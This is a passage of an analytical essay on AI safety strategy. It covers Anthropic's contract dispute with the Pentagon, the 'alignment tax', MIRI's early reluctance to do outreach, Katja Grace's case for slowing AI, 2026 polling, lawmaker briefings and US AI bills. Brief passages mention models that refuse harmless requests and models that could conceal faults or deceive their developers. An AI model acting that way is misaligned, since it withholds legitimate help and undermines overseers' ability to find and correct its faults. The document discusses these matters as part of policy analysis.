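A developer can also lose business by limiting what customers may do with its model, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

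Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology based on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

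Anthropic was the first leading AI company whose models US officials could use on classified networks. After the dispute began, Pentagon officials said they had also cleared xAI and OpenAI models for classified systems, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026). Experts called it highly unusual to apply the "supply chain risk" label to an American company.

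Estimates of the loss vary widely. The contract was worth $200 million. According to TechRound, Anthropic's chief financial officer said in court papers that hundreds of millions of dollars of expected 2026 revenue were at risk, and that the company could lose up to $5 billion in sales if the government discouraged companies more broadly from working with it. Insiders told Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that Anthropic could lose tens of billions over the coming years. The larger figures need some caution, because Anthropic was asking a court for relief and had good reason to stress the damage. Hegseth had said that defense contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with the company, but Fortune (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's account, the formal designation covered only their work on defense contracts.

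Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and Anthropic has since asked the full court to rehear the case. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. If that is right, other developers will have to consider the risk of the same penalty before they set their own limits.

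The insiders who spoke to Axios considered Claude vastly better for warfare than any competing model. A benchmark would therefore have shown no tax, yet Anthropic lost the customer. The case supports the early writers' fear that a developer with scruples can lose business to others. But it is weaker evidence about alignment, because Anthropic was restricting what people could do with an obedient model, which is a different problem from getting the model to obey. The penalty also came from a government using its legal powers, whereas most customers can only take their business elsewhere.

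Some customers pay for trust, and it is probably worth most to those who would bear the harm themselves. A bank that lets an agent move money would suffer directly from the agent's mistakes, so it has a reason to prefer a developer with a good safety record. Anthropic's reputation may have helped it with such customers, but its models were also among the most capable, and nobody has separated the value of its reputation from the value of its products. The Pentagon saw Anthropic's limits on the use of its models as a reason not to buy, but losing that work did not prevent the company's huge stock market listing.

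### The verdict on the alignment tax

The assumption that safety would be a heavy competitive disadvantage is *refuted* for everyday behavior. Training large models to follow instructions and be useful costs little compared with building them, and customers prefer the result. Training them to refuse harmful requests is a greater disadvantage, mostly because they also refuse some harmless ones, but this disadvantage has shrunk as methods have improved. A developer that skipped both kinds of training would not win by default, although MIRI had expected careless projects to do so.

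The size of the tax is *open* for dangerous capabilities and hidden faults. The methods with a small tax depend on people noticing bad behavior, and no one knows how large the tax would be for finding and removing faults in a model that could conceal them. MIRI had in mind something even more demanding, an AI whose goals would survive its self-modifications. No leading company has tried to build one, so nobody has measured the tax, and this part of the assumption was *bypassed*.

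Researchers had good reason to revise their estimates after 2022, because they finally had measurements. The success of InstructGPT showed that customers will pay for a model that does what they ask, but some people treated it as evidence that safety in general pays for itself. It gave no reason to expect customers to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly happen to other people.

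## The case for working quietly

A government can require safety measures that customers won't pay for. Yet for much of the 2010s, many of the people most worried about AI made little effort to win over voters or politicians, and some discouraged others from trying. Three separate beliefs led to this quiet way of working:

- The public would not care.
- Governments could not do anything useful in time.
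- Talking would do harm, by attracting people who wanted to build AI, making the issue partisan or costing researchers their credibility.

Only the first of these reasons depends on the public being indifferent. Someone who expected voters to be terrified could still keep quiet, fearing that voters would demand a useless law or that AI companies would stop listening to safety researchers. A poll that found widespread concern would be evidence against indifference, but it wouldn't show that governments can act in time or that publicity is harmless.

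### Why MIRI cut its outreach

MIRI did a lot of outreach in its early years, mainly through its yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. After Singularity University took over the conference, MIRI (2013) decided to put much less effort into outreach. MIRI was not sure that more outreach would add much, and groups at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do the same work with prestige it could not match.

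MIRI's *2013 in Review* comes closest to evidence that MIRI doubted the public. Its staff had spoken about superintelligence at two universities, three technology companies and a conference for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Only the talks to the effective altruists led to donations that MIRI knew of. MIRI blamed "inferential distance", meaning that most listeners had to absorb too many unfamiliar ideas before the argument made sense. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which teaches reasoning skills, worked much better and had become the most common way for new donors and researchers to discover MIRI's circle.

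MIRI doubted that strangers would follow its argument well enough to help. But it was looking for donors and researchers, and the talks reached only about 200 people. A voter can support a law that requires safety tests without understanding why an AI might resist correction, and MIRI did not try to measure that kind of support.

A year later, in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI cut outreach further and left most of it to the university groups and to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. It reported that these others were having substantial success and that AI researchers had begun to ask what they could work on. MIRI stepped back because others were doing outreach well, so it was hardly assuming that nobody would listen.

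MIRI became more secretive for different reasons. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that it would keep most results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Its researchers wanted to work quickly without having to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders. They also worried that an insight about alignment might help someone build more capable AI, much as probability theory became central to image recognition even though it can't recognize a picture of a cat by itself. Some had found that they thought more freely at closed retreats, where they could share an idea without first considering what it might lead to.

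That policy applied to technical results, and a researcher can warn a newspaper about AI without revealing any. In the same update, MIRI said that well-targeted outreach could be highly valuable. It left this work to others because it thought outreach and field-building already made up most of the world's work on AGI safety.

### Doubts about governments

The evidence that people doubted governments is better, though their reasons were often thin. For MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), Jonah Sinick looked at how policymakers had handled earlier risks. He thought climate change was a poor comparison, partly because it mostly harms poor countries rather than the policymakers themselves. The 2008 financial crisis seemed closer because it hurt many powerful people who had failed to prevent it. Officials had ignored warnings, and no agency was responsible for some risks.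 Sinick called this "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers would deal with AI successfully. But he relied on one book about the crisis. He also noted that governments may have acted surprisingly fast on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and MIRI drew no confident conclusion.

The expected route to AGI probably mattered more. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a 2023 forum discussion, several people recalled the old expectation that someone would build AGI in a basement. Lobbying makes little sense if no government knows about the decisive project, but much more sense if AGI needs a large company and a warehouse full of chips.

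Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gave a different reason for pessimism. It describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent responded, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky explained the difference by saying that people fear looking foolish more than wasting effort. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone leave without embarrassment.

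Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of a running AGI would work as an alarm, because experts would dispute every earlier sign. Even inventors can misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky also doubted that a clear warning would help much. He argued that a system whose failures are already severe and obvious will not become competent at the next shock, which he called the "law of continued failure".

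Yudkowsky wrote the essay for people who wanted to put off alignment work until AGI was visibly near, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to give up on the public. He attributes people's silence to fear of looking foolish, not indifference. If he is right, a few respected scientists who openly say they are worried can make it easier for everyone else to speak, so his explanation supports publicity.

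The prediction has held up fairly well. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved in public in 2023, the writer Gwern observed that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", in a comment quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. Since nothing terrible has happened yet, people can disagree about whether an incident is a warning or a minor bug. But governments often pass laws without unanimous agreement, so the lack of an alarm doesn't show that they will fail to act.

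Soares doubted that governments would act well enough, arguing in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that even COVID-19 had not led them to do what was needed to prevent worse pandemics. Commenters pointed out that few countries have acquired nuclear weapons and that governments have destroyed most of the world's chemical weapons under verification. One person replied that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading and had the power to pressure smaller states. This makes the nuclear case less encouraging in general, but the same conditions could hold for AI if the few leading countries came to fear it.

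### Grace's reply to the reasons for not trying

Katja Grace challenged all of this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which came out three weeks after ChatGPT. She thought people who worried about AI had a double standard. They had spent some fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed the idea of getting people to slow down as too ambitious. She had collected their reasons for dismissing it in conversation and answered most of them.

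| Reason for not trying | Grace's answer |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives up a valuable technology | Countries have held back human cloning, nuclear power and much medical research, often without a treaty |
| Persuading enough people is hopeless | She recalled no trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, some of whom, such as a makeup artist, were already worried |
| It would betray friends who build AI | Many AI researchers see a serious risk too, and people outside the safety community could do the campaigning |
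| Regulators don't understand AI | It takes far less understanding to slow something down than to make it work well |
| A delay of a year or two is pointless | Researchers would have more time, and politics and public opinion can change quickly |

Her evidence for restraint is strong. For example, the US government banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Societies do give up valuable things out of caution, sometimes too much of it. But nobody had built a large industry on human cloning before governments restricted it, whereas AI companies have customers and investors who would resist similar limits.

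Her answer about regulators is weaker, because a poorly targeted rule can slow safety research or burden careful companies more than careless ones. She acknowledged that her conversations with strangers are only anecdotes. She also did not resolve the objection that rapid progress now might prevent a more dangerous jump later.

Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, who had made the objection about friends more forcefully. He expected a campaign for regulation to fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought it would make AI researchers see safety researchers as enemies and Luddites. Grace replied that this might be a reason to fear punishment, but that calling for caution was not a betrayal, since nobody has a right to endanger the world. Her reply does not address the practical risk that companies would stop listening.

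The objection she examined most closely was that a slowdown would hand victory to someone worse. The blogger Scott Alexander had suggested that it would mostly affect the United States and the most careful companies. Grace answered with a simple game. Two players each have ten units of wealth, and building a powerful AI costs one. If only one player builds, that player takes the other's ten. If anyone builds, there is also a probability *p* that the AI destroys everything, in which case both players lose their ten. When the other player does not build, building is worth

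−1 − 10p + 10(1 − p) = 9 − 20p

and holding back is worth 0. When the other player does build, building is worth −1 − 10p and holding back is worth −10, because the player who held back loses everything either way.

If *p* is 0, this is an ordinary arms race, and each player should build whatever the other does. Grace also worked out the case where *p* is 0.5. Building alone is then worth −1, so a player should hold back if the other does. If the other builds, the player should build too, since −6 is better than −10. With her numbers, copying the other player is best whenever *p* is between 0.45 and 0.9, and above that nobody should build.

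With Grace's payoffs, the game is still an arms race when the chance of human extinction is 5 to 10 percent, the typical AI researcher's estimate in the surveys Grace cites. But those payoffs were only illustrative, and Grace noted that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building the AI. If destruction means a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone is worth 9 − 110*p*, and copying the other player becomes the best choice once *p* exceeds about 8 percent. Both players can then safely stop, but only if each believes that the other sees the danger and will stop too. They are unlikely to believe this if the people who understand the danger keep quiet about it.

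Grace ended with a tentative guess that some attempts to slow AI down would be worthwhile. She mainly asked people to think about such attempts before ruling them out.

### Did publicity feed the race?

The best argument for keeping quiet is that early publicity reached people who then built leading AI companies. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai summarizes an article reporting that Shane Legg first heard about AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky made an introduction to the investor Peter Thiel. Dai thinks MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI predictably inspired both DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race.

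Byrnes replied that Dai was conflating the decision to try to build a Friendly AI with the decision to tell people loudly that superintelligence was coming and mattered. MIRI could have worked on its own AI without giving talks or introducing anyone to investors. The introduction to Thiel is therefore evidence about the effects of publicity and networking, not of MIRI's plan. The talk in 2000 was not a warning, because Yudkowsky did not yet think AI was dangerous.

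Byrnes accepted that, at least at first glance, drawing attention to superintelligence had probably brought it closer. But the attention had also helped create the field of alignment, and he leaned toward telling people when their lives are at risk. In 2004, Dai had himself urged the institute to publicize the dangers.

The evidence shows that Yudkowsky met or influenced important people, but not what they would have done otherwise. Legg might have learned about AGI from someone else, and DeepMind might have found another investor. Dai offers no similar chain of events for OpenAI. The success of neural networks after 2012 would probably have drawn large companies into AI anyway. Publicity may have sped up the race by months or years, or hardly at all, so the claim that it contributed to the race is *open*.

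Even if the claim is true, it is a poor reason to avoid the general public. The people in Dai's story were a future founder and an investor, and they learned that AGI might be possible and extremely powerful. Few voters or legislators are in a position to start an AI company. Someone who feared speeding up the race should have been most careful around technologists, yet MIRI's early appeals had mostly reached people interested in future technology. The argument was also weaker by 2022, because several rich companies were already competing and knew that AI was important.

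### Unprepared for attention

The drawbacks of staying quiet became clearer after ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation. The 2023 discussion was started by someone who had read LessWrong for at least ten years and who asked why the field had no plans ready for that moment. The questioner argued that in 20 years it could have trained speakers, found political allies and written material for people at every level of education, but admitted that this was obvious only in hindsight.

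One person rejected the premise and thought public communication had gone very well. After two decades of groundwork, senior scientists had endorsed the concern, newspapers were sympathetic and the British government was paying for safety research. Others pointed out that some people had prepared, including many who had worked on AI policy in Washington since before 2022 but seldom posted on LessWrong. Another participant had switched from technical research to outreach that year after noticing that well-connected people were becoming anxious about AI.

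The most common explanation for working quietly was a lack of people. A former member of the Oxford institute recalled that around 2019 colleagues expected a damaging quarrel between researchers who worried about AI ethics and those who worried about AI safety. They had ideas for preventing it, such as attending each other's conferences, but nobody had time. A project to test public messages about extreme risks also produced nothing. The former member still thought the staff had made the right choices, because senior people were working on projects like *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, which later reached people at the United Nations.

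A shortage of people fairly excuses leaving work undone, but it doesn't explain why some members of the field opposed the work. One participant said that people around MIRI and LessWrong had actively resisted any campaign to persuade a mass audience. In 2022 a contest for short arguments about AI risk caused a dispute on LessWrong because it seemed too political. Another participant explained that MIRI had wanted to protect clear thinking, which politics often undermines. That is a real danger, but politicians were going to take up AI eventually whether or not the field was ready.

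Some preparation would also have been cheap. One participant thought that, several years earlier, a donor should have spent up to $1 million on five to ten accessible books about AI and other major risks. One million dollars is about 7 percent of what Open Philanthropy alone had given MIRI by July 2022. A researcher at an AI company regretted that the field had no bold proposals ready, because people in it had expected their requests to grow gradually as they convinced more people.

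MIRI (2024) wrote that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected. That was a good reason to change its mind about the public, though MIRI also turned to governments because it had lost hope in its own research. If people were willing to listen in 2023, the earlier reluctance to talk to them looks more damaging, and the good reception that year doesn't show that the field had prepared well.

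The field may be about to repeat the mistake. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that a serious but survivable AI failure now looks more likely than early writers assumed, and that almost nobody is planning how to respond to one.

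## How the public and politicians responded

In 2023 people who had worked quietly, or had spoken mainly to researchers, began to take their case to the public. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and GPT-4 followed in March. That month Yudkowsky wrote an article for TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with an international agreement to enforce it. The article was the most-visited page on TIME's website for a week.

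In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Later that year Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a doomsday scenario.

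MIRI's new chief executive was one of the guests. The institute turned to policy and communication that year, encouraged by a better reception than it had expected. If governments would not yet agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later.

MIRI still thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, though more likely to work than anything else it knew of. One of its staff disagreed and expected technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

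### What Americans tell pollsters

By autumn 2026 pollsters had asked Americans about AI in many ways, and the answers depended heavily on the question.

| Poll (2026) | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September, 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC, September, same adults | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |
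| Quinnipiac, September, 1,202 adults | Do you support independent safety standards, even if they slow development? | 86% yes |
| AP-NORC, October, 1,119 adults | Which issues are among the most important in your vote? | Economy 85%, Iran war 64%, AI 35% |
| Gallup, October, registered voters | Which issues are extremely important to your vote? | Iran 47%, data-center construction 30% |
| Punchbowl News, April, senior congressional staff | Which three issues will matter most to voters? | Inflation 93%, AI or data centers 6% |

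The September AP-NORC figures come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) compiles the Quinnipiac, Gallup and October AP-NORC results. The staff survey is *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026).

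Opinion polls largely contradict the belief that the public would not care. Most Democrats (76 percent) and most Republicans (54 percent) told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Some people who worked quietly had feared that publicity would make the issue partisan, but so far neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trust the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trust the Republicans more, and 39 percent trust neither.

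AI ranks much lower when polls also ask about other issues. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84 percent of registered voters told the Pew Research Center that the economy was very important to their vote. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that on Gallup's stricter wording, "extremely important", the economy and health care each reached 50 percent, while data centers were 20 points lower. Even the 35 percent for AI in October overstates its importance, because people could name several issues and most who named AI must also have named the economy.

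The congressional staff could name only three issues, and they were guessing what voters cared about. They also answered in April, before most of the AI incidents of 2026. Their 6 percent is therefore a poor estimate of public concern, but it is good evidence that their offices felt little pressure about AI that spring.

The gap between agreement and salience (how much weight people give an issue when they vote) matters because politicians respond to votes they might lose. Suppose 86 percent of voters want a safety law and 14 percent oppose it. If 2 percent of the supporters would change their vote over the law, a politician who opposes it loses 0.86 × 0.02, or about 1.7 percent of the electorate. If 20 percent of the opponents would do the same, a politician who supports it loses 0.14 × 0.20, or 2.8 percent. Opposing the law is therefore safer, even though most voters want it. Supporting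 it would become safer once a little over 3 percent of supporters were ready to switch, so a modest rise in salience could matter more than persuading the last few doubters.

Donors can shift this balance further. A campaign fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had $125 million to spend on the midterms, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

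### Briefing lawmakers

Between late 2024 and May 2025, an advisor from ControlAI, a campaign group based in Britain, briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures. More than four in five knew AI mainly from occasionally using chatbots. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. About one in three of the lawmakers the group met signed a statement about extinction, although policy experts had warned that none would.

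By early 2026 ControlAI reported briefing more than 150 lawmakers and winning the support of 112. That is a much higher rate than one in three, so some may have signed without a briefing, or later signers may have found it easier to sign after others had. The lawmakers who agreed to a meeting were probably also more open to the message than their colleagues. Still, the group disproved the experts' prediction by asking lawmakers for their support.

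The statement required little of its signatories and did not commit them to a vote or a particular bill. It noted that leading scientists and company heads had called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and said that superintelligence would threaten national and global security. It asked the government to keep its earlier promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems.

A skeptical reader of ControlAI's results counted only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112. The rest sat in the House of Lords, whose power is limited, or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The skeptic looked up five of the 35 at random. One had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence, but for the others the skeptic found either nothing on AI or only remarks about deepfakes, sexualized images and data centers. A separate motion that February about chatbots and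 children had attracted 33 members, which suggests that 35 is an ordinary number for a critical statement about AI.

In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates, one about extinction risk and one about a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. ControlAI credits its campaign with both. The head of a French safety group was impressed, but the skeptic was not, because the Lords debate several subjects every working day. The government's own AI bill remained stalled. The briefings therefore show that lawmakers will listen and lend their names, but there is little evidence yet that many will devote time or political capital to the issue.

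### The midterms and the bills

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first large test of whether AI could influence how people voted. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale described AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. The firm expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

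*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the news site Transformer, was more doubtful about AI's effect on voters, judging that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it also found that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly, that groups favoring safety had done well, and that strong legislation now seemed much more likely.

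These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because candidates can talk about an issue a lot without it changing many votes. The polls taken before the election fit Transformer's view better. The campaign groups' records are weak evidence either way, because the groups choose which races to enter, and a strong election for one party can help its candidates win whatever they say about AI. Finding out whether AI changed votes would require comparing similar districts where it was and was not a campaign issue.

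Politicians may act on an issue before it decides elections if they expect that it eventually will. By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

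| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

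The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what MIRI wants, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three bills is law, and each would need President Trump's signature. He has opposed slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

The states have gone further. In 2025, California passed the first law aimed at leading AI developers, requiring them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York followed that December, and Illinois added a requirement for yearly independent audits in July 2026. When Congress considered freezing such state laws in 2025, the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1. These laws do more than the early pessimists about government expected, but they still mostly require disclosure, and none of the three states requires an independent test before release.

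### What people are worried about

MIRI's case rests on the danger of losing control of a superintelligence, but the worries that fill town halls are more immediate. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern was his job. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. According to EconoTimes, 72 percent of adults told Quinnipiac they would oppose an AI data center in their community.

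More people seem to want human control of AI than worry about AI escaping it. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, 70 percent wanted humans to stay in control of decisions, but only 36 percent were concerned about AI escaping control, down from 67 percent two years earlier. Concern may have risen since, because the survey probably predates the agent incidents that OpenAI disclosed in autumn 2026. In the AP-NORC poll, keeping AI under human control ranked about equally with protecting workers, but that does not necessarily mean loss of control worries people just as much. "Human control" can mean that a person should approve a loan or a missile strike, which has little to do with a superintelligence.

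Nearer harms also move more people to act. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab reported a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of their willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and harm to relationships 38. Human extinction came last with 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some action as well as stated intentions.

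Behavior outside the trial fits this ranking. In February 2026, about 300 people attended the largest protest so far by the campaign group PauseAI, in London. Around the same time, a petition against a planned data center in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and ended the project. The comparison is a little unfair, because signing a petition takes less effort than traveling to a march, and stopping one building is far easier than stopping superintelligence.

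In a study of 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. This counters the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present problems. It doesn't show that people who first worry about their electricity bills will come to worry about superintelligence.

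A law can be extended to new harms even if public concern stays narrow. The death of Molly Russell, a teenager to whom Instagram's algorithm had shown harmful content, did much to bring about Britain's Online Safety Act. Ministers have since extended the powers the Act gave the regulator to cover other harms, including AI chatbots. A law to protect children from dangerous chatbots might likewise set up testing and incident reporting that would help with more capable AI.

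Campaigners who hope that public anger about nearer worries will lead to protection against superintelligence need to consider what the resulting laws would require. An age check keeps a child away from a chatbot but does nothing about a model that deceives its developers. A company can satisfy a town's objections to a data center by building it in a desert instead, with its own power plant.

### How plainly to speak

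This evidence has contributed to a dispute about tactics. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argued that people who believe AI may kill everyone should say so, politely and without embarrassment. He argued that listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief or makes a proposal that does not match the stated danger. Soares recalled a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest thing the other guests would say was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

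His main evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before it came out. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified support and one said there was no time. But most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would endorse it publicly. This looks much like what ControlAI found in Britain, where people readily gave support as long as it demanded little of them.

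A failed California bill shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. A friend of Soares who helped draft the bill thought it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought it was too timid. He argued that nobody who expected extinction would ask for annual reports, and that politicians had taken the bill for an attempt to protect large companies from competition. He acknowledged that the veto was consistent with both explanations.

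Gabriel Alfour, who designed ControlAI's campaign, made a harsher version of the case in 2026, arguing that lawmakers mostly lack information and that persuading them is the easiest step once they have it. He accused safety groups of spending a decade inventing clever reasons not to tell the public about extinction, giving AI companies a head start. The skeptic who had counted the signatures objected that such a serious charge needed better evidence than 112 names. The skeptic also noticed that the one speech on superintelligence relied heavily on Apollo Research's experiments testing AI models, the kind of technical work Alfour was disparaging.

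People who work inside institutions defend a slower approach. A co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, estimates that 70 percent of its work, such as writing a private memo for one official, is invisible. In France, perhaps three or four people in the executive branch decide AI policy, and they all know one another, so an advocate who arrives with a fixed speech may put all of them off. He prefers to help officials with whatever they are working on and raise his larger concerns after earning some trust. CeSIA used this approach to get questions about whistleblowers and severe risks into an international reporting framework for AI developers.

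The weakness of this approach is that outsiders cannot tell whether it is working. One critic pointed out that people who work out of public view avoid criticism and face no consequences when they fail, and that a trusted advisor has a reason not to raise unwelcome subjects. The co-founder conceded that insiders can lose their access after an election and that public pressure may have created much of that access.

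Others want to lead with nearer harms, which move more people and can also reach those who reject the argument about extinction. One forum commenter thought the extinction risk was massively overblown and would never join a movement devoted to it, but would gladly join one about the harms already visible. However, campaigners may exaggerate a harm they do not much care about. Oliver Habryka accused ControlAI of doing this in its earlier campaign against deepfakes. He thought the campaign was misleading and suspected it was a way to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading.

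The evidence favors speaking plainly in private meetings, where ControlAI and Soares have both done better than experienced people predicted, and focusing on nearer harms to fill a town hall. A group can do both honestly if it really wants the nearer harm fixed and does not hide its larger concern. Soares allowed for working with a politician on shared interests while disagreeing about the rest, but he objected to people who fear superintelligence talking only about terrorists.

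### The verdict on public indifference

The belief that the public would not care is *refuted* as a claim about opinion. Large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans want AI under human control, and most adults think it is developing too fast. The belief is only *narrowed* when it comes to priorities. Few voters put AI ahead of prices, health care or a war, but many will turn out to stop a data center near their homes. MIRI had good reason to give up its low expectations.

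It is less clear that speaking up would have worked before ChatGPT. Katja Grace had no trouble discussing the risk with strangers, and MIRI found in 2023 that people with no background in the subject could follow the argument, which did not rely on any experience with chatbots. But ControlAI's briefings used material that did not exist before 2023. Because a stranger's word was not enough, the advisor who gave them opened with the one-sentence statement and its famous signatures, then showed press cuttings and experiments on real models. Lawmakers who remained unimpressed had often had only dull experiences with AI, as had nearly everyone in 2015.

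Events may also persuade people better than advocates do. CeSIA's co-founder thinks that Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model that raised fears about cyberattacks, and the company's dispute with the Pentagon did more to raise awareness than any open letter. If he is right, an early campaign would have lacked its most persuasive examples. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 similarly said that bluntness that works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

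Nobody ran a serious public campaign in those years, so it is still unknown whether one would have worked. It probably would not have produced laws, because even now, with far more evidence and public concern, Congress has passed none of the three bills. It might have produced the signatures sooner. Hinton and Bengio were already famous in their field before 2022, and a statement from scientists of that standing later got ControlAI a hearing.
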